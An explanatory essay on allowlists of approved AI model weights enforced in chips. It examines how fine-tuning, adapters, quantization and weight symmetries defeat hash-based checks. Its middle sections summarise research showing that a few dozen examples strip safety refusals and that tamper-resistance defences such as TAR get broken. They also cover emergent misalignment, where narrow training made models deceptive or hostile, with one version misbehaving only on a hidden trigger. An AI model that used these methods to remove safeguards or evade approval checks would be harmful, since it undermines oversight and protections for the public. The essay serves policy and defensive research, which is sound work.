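# Allowlists of approved AI model weights and the problem of fine-tuning

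## What an allowlist of model weights is meant to do

An allowlist of model weights is a list of AI models that some authority has approved, together with a mechanism that keeps computers from running any others. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and whoever has the files containing them can run the model. Several writers on AI governance want to build the check into the specialised chips that run large models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so that a chip would refuse to load any model not on the list. But weights are easy to change. Someone who has an approved model can train it a little further, producing a different model that the authority has never examined.

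### Models and their modified copies

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it writes better discharge summaries. Someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Both use the same method and end up with new weights.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weight file exactly as the developer published it, so checking only that file won't reveal the change. The new weights can instead be kept in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the computer adds to a model to change its behaviour. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is very small. For example, a weight matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it consists of two thin matrices, one 4096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4096, which together hold 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536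 numbers, 1/256 as many. The computer multiplies the thin matrices together to get a matrix of the original shape, then adds it to the original.

Other changes involve little or no training. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Quantization changes nearly every stored number, but is usually meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them. All of these methods produce derivatives, which are models made from another model's weights. Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs, so it carries over some of the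 behaviour but none of the weights.

Engineers identify a file exactly by its hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two files could in principle share a hash, but with a good hash function nobody knows how to find such a pair. To create a digital signature, the signer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this signer approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, unless the signer investigated that before signing.

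### What people have proposed

The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* (August 2026) proposes the plainest version of the idea. GPUs would refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, modeled on the HTTPS certificates that websites obtain from a certificate authority. The proposal is motivated by cyberattacks. The most capable models mostly run on servers that their developers control, where the developers can screen inputs and outputs and watch for abuse across a long conversation. These safeguards are absent when people download a model and run it themselves.

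The analogy with HTTPS certificates is weaker than it looks because, as the post's author admits, nobody has a comparable test for the safety of a model. An ordinary certificate confirms that whoever runs a site controls its domain name, which a computer can check in seconds, and many fraudulent sites have one. The post instead proposes to assume that laboratories release models with decent safeguards trained in, let those original releases run, and deny computing power to fine-tuned variants. The proposal depends heavily on that assumption, since the check would show only that nobody had changed the model after release. To spare researchers and hobbyists, the author suggests limiting the rule to dangerously powerful models, for example those at or above ASL-3, a level on the risk scale that the AI company Anthropic applies to its own models. The check would go into CUDA, Nvidia's software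 layer for its GPUs, though one commenter would rather have it in the chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys tools for policing a treaty on AI, including a more ambitious version of the allowlist that would involve governments. If nearly all the world's AI chips were under a governance authority, the authority could restrict them to running or training models that an international body had approved. Restricting training would block unauthorised fine-tuning itself, whereas the proposal in the forum post would let people fine-tune models but prevent the results from running.

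*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compliance-locked" chips, which will not run workloads that break agreed rules. In one design, the chip signs a record of the models, code and data behind its results. An inspecting party reviews these records and periodically sends back a signed confirmation, and the chip slows down if the confirmations stop. An allowlist of weights could be one of the rules, but in this design the review comes after the computation, so an operator could run a forbidden model before losing any computing power. Baker and colleagues also mention fully automatic checks on the chip, which they consider more ambitious.

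A rival scheme, proposed in 2026 by the Substack writer andrekramermsc, would require publication instead of approval. Advanced chips would compute a checksum (in effect a hash) of a model's weights and refuse to run or train the model unless the weights, and any later changes to them, were public. This rule alone would allow a harmful derivative as long as its maker published it. The scheme is meant to prevent secrecy, and andrekramermsc accepts that other safeguards could be used with it.

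### The precedent of signed software

Phones already work in roughly this way. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, whose hardware prevents unauthorised apps from being installed. The technique is called code signing. Each app carries a signature that traces back to Apple, and the phone verifies it. If someone has altered the app, the check fails.

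Company computers often have application allowlists, in which an administrator specifies the programs that staff may run. The administrator can specify a program by its hash, which identifies one exact version, so every update needs a new entry. Specifying it by its publisher's signature is less work, but also allows whatever that publisher signs later. An authority that keeps an allowlist of model weights can also use either hashes or signatures, but using signatures leaves part of the decision to the developers.

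The precedent fails when users want to modify what they run. Hardly anyone wants to edit the apps on a phone, but people who download model weights very often want to edit them. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August lists modifying a model, along with downloading, inspecting and running it, as part of what "open weight" means. The precedent also depends on the device's owner not attacking the check. Most phone owners welcome a check that keeps out malicious apps and don't try to defeat it, but CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms of this sort are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.

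### Who controls the machine

People who propose checking weights have at least three aims, and a check that is sufficient for one can be useless for another.

The easiest case is an honest operator who controls the machine and wants to know that a file is intact. The file might have been corrupted during download, or an intruder might have swapped it somewhere between the developer and the operator. The operator can detect either problem by comparing the file's hash with one that the developer published through a trustworthy channel, which requires no special chip. andrekramermsc suggests that a verification scheme could start this modestly, by assuring people that the model in use is the one its developer published. Verification is harder when the operator's customer wants the assurance, because the customer doesn't control the machine. The customer needs attestation, a statement signed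 by the hardware about which software or data it has loaded, and has to trust that the operator cannot forge it.

A second aim is to let a developer run its secret weights in someone else's data centre without the operator copying them or using them outside the agreed terms. Scher and Thiergart describe giving each chip its own private key and encrypting the weights so that only the chosen chips can decrypt them. A memo on special security hardware for AI chips, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), adds that the chips could release the weights only under specific rules. This gives the developer leverage over an operator who physically controls the machine and may be hostile, because the operator has only an encrypted file unless the chip decrypts it. The protection fails if someone extracts a key from a chip.

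The forum post of August 2026 instead aims to stop a hostile operator from misusing a capable model whose weights are already public. This operator owns the machine, holds the weights unencrypted, and can alter them at any time. The chip itself therefore has to refuse to run unapproved weights, even though its owner wants that refusal to fail. Every chip that could run the model needs this restriction, since one unrestricted cluster is enough for misuse.

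These authors differ more over how hostile they assume the operator to be than over any technical question. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum post from June 2023, proposed disabling GPUs that lack signed drivers and a periodic go-ahead from a regulator. It conceded that the scheme does nothing, in the limit, against an extremely capable adversary who holds both the hardware and the software. The post defended the scheme anyway, because the leading developers operate in countries where large companies mostly obey the law, and its main use would be to rule out accidental violations. Scher and Thiergart instead assume well-resourced states that are trying to cheat. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise want chip mechanisms that resist skilled attackers, potentially up to state level.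 Both positions are coherent, but it would be a mistake to present a mechanism that meets the 2023 post's standard as an answer to the problem that Scher and Thiergart pose.

### Why open weights make this pressing

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. They cannot recall them. One response is to release models more carefully, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. An allowlist in the chips is a response to the models that are published anyway.

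How much that matters depends on how good the downloadable models are, and the best are only months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also roughly two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with private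 models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the true frontier.

Other measures give somewhat different figures. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private data. That difference is a reason to be a little wary of scores on public tests. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, which gives an authority little time to examine a model, decide whether to approve it, and send the decision to millions of chips.

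For now, the size of large models helps the authority enforce its list. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs far more memory than any single GPU has, so running it at a useful speed takes equipment that a government could hope to track. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could bring all consumer hardware under such an authority, so a list probably couldn't stop people from running a dangerous model that fits on a home computer.

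### The dilemma

The strictest list allows a file only if its hash matches an approved one. This rule is simple to state, but it rejects many harmless files. A 4-bit copy of an approved model fails, and so does the hospital's fine-tuned version, even if it is safer than the original. These false rejects affect the people who had the best reasons to choose open weights. The forum post's exemption for weaker models helps only in part, because the most capable models are also the ones people most want to adapt.

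A looser list would admit any model sufficiently close to an approved one, which requires a definition of "close". Distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between behaviours. Quantization changes almost every stored number, usually with the aim of preserving the model's behaviour, while a rank-8 adapter adds less than half a percent to the size of the matrix it modifies and may be intended to make the model behave quite differently. A list that relies on weight distance therefore risks false accepts, meaning that it lets through models it should refuse. Checking that a model descends from an approved one is not enough either, because harmful and harmless derivatives have the same ancestry.

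The phrase "original releases only" is already awkward to apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's announcement describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its weights are derivative, and it counts as an original release only because Moonshot made it. Maier reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) before publishing the weights. An authority might reasonably approve those weights, but someone who wanted to restore the ability would start by training them further, which is also how Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3.

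## What fine-tuning changes, what it costs, and whether weights can resist it

Fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses and what it is able to do. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge, so a small amount of inexpensive further training can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. Giving a model a dangerous ability it never had takes more data, money and skill.

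### Removing refusals

In an early demonstration, Xiangyu Qi and coauthors compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a model's safeguards could be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites both results.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*. They tried to break the safeguards of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with special defences. They attacked each model in nine ways, searching over 40 combinations of settings each time. They graded the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test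 of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models ended up scoring above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Attacks using LoRA adapters averaged 0.81, compared with 0.82 for retraining all the weights.

The condition about general ability matters. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it, one attack on Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, made the model score as very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, a high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that the answers would work in practice, because a small model that has stopped refusing to explain a weapon may well explain it wrongly.

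Larger models know more, and in preliminary tests their size did not protect them. With 64 harmful examples, the same researchers took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight versions reached under the same kind of attack. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues also brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its scores on general benchmarks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

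### Safeguards lost by accident

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. In the TamperBench tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the effect of typical fine-tuning, because the researchers reported whichever settings did the most damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes wouldn't look for those settings, but it also might not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

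Some safeguards are especially easy to damage this way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working after further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. So a derivative's purpose is weak evidence of its safety, and an authority that approved the hospital's model because it trusted the hospital could be approving a model with damaged safeguards.

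### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The accidental damage can go beyond lost refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. On a set of questions chosen to bring out such behavior, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested.

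Insecure code alone doesn't seem to cause the effect, which disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a security class. One explanation is that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would slip bad code to an unsuspecting user, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a chosen trigger appeared in the prompt, so someone testing it without knowing the trigger would have seen a normal model.

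Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine, and got up to 40% misaligned answers. They found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a single rank-1 adapter could cause it. For the 4096-by-4096 matrix in the earlier example, such an adapter would hold 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself.

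The damage is easy to repair once someone notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. A malicious user has little need for emergent misalignment, since training directly for the harmful behaviour is simpler. Emergent misalignment matters to an allowlist mainly because an honest developer with a flawed dataset could unknowingly submit a badly behaved model for approval.

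### Adding ability

Wallace and colleagues also tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity.

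The fine-tuned model scored substantially higher on biology. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o3.

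Cybersecurity training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string to recover. It improved performance on held-out professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

They explain the difference by saying that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and making better use of a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Poor management of long tasks, such as giving up too early on a promising approach, held the model back, and specialised training didn't fix that. So even an expensive effort worked largely by releasing ability the model already had and connecting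 it to outside information.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. This conclusion offers little reassurance about later models. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not train on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. More importantly, an attacker can unlock more capability by fine-tuning a model that is better at long tasks. Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits suggests that a 2025 model's poor hacking is no longer much of a guide to what newer models can do.

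An authority would need results from this kind of test for every model on its list, but few developers publish them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers were thoroughly testing their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

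### Training a model to resist tampering

An allowlist would be much easier to run if approved weights could resist harmful fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Starting from a model with an ordinary safeguard, each round goes as follows:

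1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on dangerous material, as an attacker would. In the main experiments this simulated attack lasted 64 steps, a step being one update of the weights.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded, using a penalty that is low if the attacked copy is still ignorant or unhelpful on the dangerous topic.
3. Work out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have succeeded less.
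4. Work out separately how to preserve the model's performance on harmless text, then update the original weights with both corrections and discard the copy.

Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this for 750 rounds. In symbols, they looked for weights θ that make the following total small:

a · average of D(attack(θ)) + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, D is the penalty for the attack's success, and R is the penalty for lost general ability. The average is over the simulated attacks. The constants a and b set how much each penalty counts, and were 4 and 1 in the biosecurity experiments. Calculating exactly how the starting weights influence the outcome of 64 further updates would take a lot of computation, so step 3 uses a shortcut. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, calculates the correction for the attacked copy, and applies that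 correction to the original.

The choice of D was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error large, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. Rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated run.

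They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table shows the percentage of biosecurity questions answered correctly, and its last column gives the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods meant to make a model forget a topic.

| Defence | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
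|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Fine-tuning mostly defeats the earlier methods. TAR mostly withstands it, but lowers the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the refusals still succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

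An average over 26 attacks is the wrong measure of security, though, because an attacker needs only one that works. The TAR developers originally claimed that their model resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version of their paper claims hundreds. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the public TAR model five times each, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of the training such as the order of the data. The TAR developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. For all three attacks, the best of the five new runs recovered more than 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

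Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had seemed to work because it made an attacker's training unstable in the first few steps, which could wreck the model before it relearned anything. Small changes to the training settings avoided this. The knowledge was still in the model, since fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and that contained none of the restricted material, restored most of the lost accuracy. With RepNoise, another defence, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely brought back the harmful answers.

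Newer defences haven't done much better. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them, including TAR, and none withstood full-strength attacks. TAR lowered the average score after malicious fine-tuning from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of these, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were tuned for the purpose. Such a defence could help against careless fine-tuning, though it wouldn't delay a malicious user for long.

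Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, with developers often reporting that a defence survives fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, and outside testers defeating it within several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and a later method called SEAM can also be defeated without fine-tuning, by attacks they were not designed to stop.

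### Leaving the knowledge out

If suppressed knowledge comes back so easily, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the enormous collection of text that a model learns from in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed everything flagged, between 8% and 10% of the documents. In a milder version, they had a small language model check the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training, and kept many of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, and found no loss of ability outside biology.

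The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

Running 10,000 steps is still fairly cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be the data. The dataset and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and text containing dangerous instructions should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. Nobody has yet measured how much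 of an obstacle the data is.

Filtering has a more basic limit because a model can use information in its prompt as well as what it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The practical danger depends on where the text comes from. If a search engine can find the answer, a person could have found it without the model, although a capable model might still help by combining many sources.

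Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Removing toxic text from the training data has not made models reliably resistant to becoming toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to comply with requests without any particular document. Filtering may also struggle with hacking, because offensive and defensive skills depend on much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

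OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results may not conflict, because halving the data on a subject still leaves a lot of it. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak by current standards, and it is unclear how thorough a filter would have to be for a model with trillions of weights. Filtering also has to happen before training, so an authority presented with a finished model can ask how the developer filtered the data but cannot change it.

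### Which harms need only a small change

A small weight change is enough when the harm depends mainly on what the model is willing to do. Fine-tuning on dozens of examples can remove refusals, and a tiny adapter can make a model deceptive or hostile. A small change can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to suppress after pretraining, as the recovery of TAR's biology scores showed. It may well reverse Moonshot's change to K3.1 Pro too. If so, approving that model would mean accepting much of the risk it would pose with its exploit-writing ability intact.

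A model that lacks the knowledge or skill altogether needs more substantial training. For specialised knowledge, the hardest part is probably assembling the data. The ability to carry out long, complicated tasks seems even harder to add, because the attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking made little progress even with a large budget and OpenAI's own methods. An attacker would do better to wait for a more capable open-weight model and remove its refusals.

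The most worrying changes for an allowlist are therefore those that need the least computing power. Gomes points out that they fall below the computing threshold at which European rules treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider. They would also be hard to catch with a chip that restricted only large training runs.

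## Deciding what counts as the same model

A chip that checks weights needs a rule for deciding whether the file it is about to load counts as an approved model. There are at least four possible rules, and each leads to different mistakes. The rule could require the file to contain exactly the same bits as the approved model, compute exactly the same function, descend from it through further training, or simply behave acceptably.

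| Standard | What an authority can check | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | The whole file, by comparing hashes | Only models that the authority was wrong to approve | Quantized copies, reordered copies, harmless fine-tuned versions |
| Identical function | Some known rearrangements of the weights, but no fast method covers every case | Files that carry hidden data, or that behave differently once someone quantizes them | Quantized copies, harmless fine-tuned versions |
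| Shared lineage | Similarities between two sets of weights | Harmful fine-tuned versions | Safe models that someone trained from scratch |
| Acceptable behaviour | Answers to a sample of prompts | Models that misbehave only on prompts nobody tried | Safe models that do badly on an imperfect test |

The authority ultimately cares about acceptable behaviour, but this is hard to measure. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with copies stored at 8 bits per weight, a mild form of quantization. The models were given harmful requests in a setup where many replies were close to the line between complying and refusing. Only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the originals word for word. An automated judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, although each copy's overall rate of harmful replies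 stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the original's. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 78% to 90% of replies. An authority therefore has to compare rates over hundreds of prompts rather than individual answers, and some of the labels behind those rates will be wrong.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if their training began from separate sets of random weights. By this definition of lineage, a model distilled from a dangerous one is independent of it, even if it has learned the same dangerous behaviour.

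### One function, many files

Two sets of weights are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. An enormous number of different files can meet this condition, because the hidden units inside a network have no natural order. Most current language models contain gated layers, which Zhu and colleagues write as

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and G, U and D are weight matrices. The function σ acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A hidden unit consists of one row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D.

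The next table shows the calculation for a layer with two hidden units and the input x = (2, 1). Here σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The reordered file lists the same two units in the opposite order.

| | Original file | Reordered file |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of G | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (3, −1) and (1, 2) |
| Rows of U | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (2, 0) |
| Columns of D | (1, −2) and (4, 1) | (4, 1) and (1, −2) |
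| σ(Gx) | (4, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Ux | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux | (16, 15) | (15, 16) |
| Output | (76, −17) | (76, −17) |

In both files, the output is the sum of 16 × (1, −2) and 15 × (4, 1). Swapping the units only changes the order of the addition, so the outputs agree for every x. But one file begins 1, 2, 3, −1 and the other begins 3, −1, 1, 2, so they have different hashes.

Real layers are much wider. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each gated layer. They can go in 11,008! orders (11,008 × 11,007 × … × 1), a number with about 39,700 digits. Specifying one of these orders takes log₂(11,008!) bits, or about 132,000. The model has 32 such layers, each of which can be reordered separately, so specifying an order for the whole model takes about 4.2 million bits. Each order gives a different file that computes the same function, and no authority could list the hashes of all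 these files.

### Scaling, invertible matrices and rounding

Reordering is one example of a change to the weights that doesn't alter the function the model computes. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) lists several more for transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models.

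Scaling is the simplest. In the example above, suppose someone doubles the first unit's row of U to (4, 0) and halves its column of D to (0.5, −1). The unit's contribution was 16 × (1, −2) and is now 32 × (0.5, −1), both of which equal (16, −32). Any nonzero factor works, so in theory there are infinitely many variants.

Invertible matrices give still more freedom. They come in through attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on information from other words. Attention consists of several parallel heads, and in each head some of the information passes through one matrix, V, and then another, O. Someone can multiply V by any invertible matrix M and multiply O by the inverse of M, and the two changes cancel:

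(V M)(M⁻¹ O) = V O

In a head that works with 128 numbers at a time, M contains 16,384 numbers, and almost any choice of them will do.

Each head also has two matrices that determine which words are relevant to each other. They allow less freedom in most current models, because a step between them, called rotary encoding, rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on how far apart two words are. A change to the two matrices cancels only if it rotates or scales each pair separately. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that, for all but a negligible set of weights, the only symmetries of attention with rotary encoding are these restricted changes, the free choice of M and the reordering of heads.

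People have ordinary reasons to change a model's weights without changing its function. Fernandez and colleagues used such changes to give each customer a slightly different copy of a model, so that the developer could trace a leak. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates weights to make them easier to quantize, and *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) searches through equivalent copies for one that compresses well. *GaugeQuant* also illustrates a weakness of functional equivalence as a standard. Its rotated model matches the original at full precision but rounds to a different quantized model, so two equivalent files may no longer be equivalent after quantization.

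On real hardware the equivalence is only approximate, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) measured the effect by randomly reordering the weights of several models at their usual 16-bit precision. Reordered copies of the open-weight model Mistral 7B had the same most likely next token as the original at about 98.7% of positions. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the figure was about 97%. In a test on the much smaller TinyLlama, reordering changed the outputs less than even mild quantization did.

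### Checking that two files are equivalent

An authority that compared outputs exactly would refuse copies that are mathematically equivalent, so it would need to allow small differences. But *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) notes that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. Model A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A is too far from C. The authority would therefore have to compare each new copy with the original, not with a copy it had admitted earlier.

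Testing many inputs can reveal a difference between two models but can't prove that there is none. Proving that two models are equivalent is intractable in general, even with perfect arithmetic. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for simple networks that use only ReLU, a computer can quickly decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every such case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks differ by less than a set amount is also coNP-complete, so allowing a tolerance doesn't help.

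These results are about the hardest cases, and an authority would rarely have to compare an arbitrary pair of models. A submitter who has reordered an approved model's weights can declare the new order. The authority then undoes the reordering and compares hashes, which takes little more work than hashing the file.

### Hashing a canonical form

The authority would not need declarations if it converted every file to a standard arrangement before hashing it. Such an arrangement is a canonical form, which *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a representation that is the same for all networks related by known symmetries. In the two-unit example, a rule could sort the units by the first number in their row of G. Both files would then start with the unit whose row is (1, 2), and their hashes would match.

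A full model needs a slightly more complex rule because all its layers share one further ordering, and changing that ordering also rearranges the columns of G. Wood and Stringer sort the numbers within each row before comparing rows, so the order of the columns doesn't affect the result. Reordering moves the stored numbers without altering them, so rounding isn't a problem. Sorting is also much easier than finding the best alignment between two networks whose numbers differ too, which *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) describes as NP-hard.

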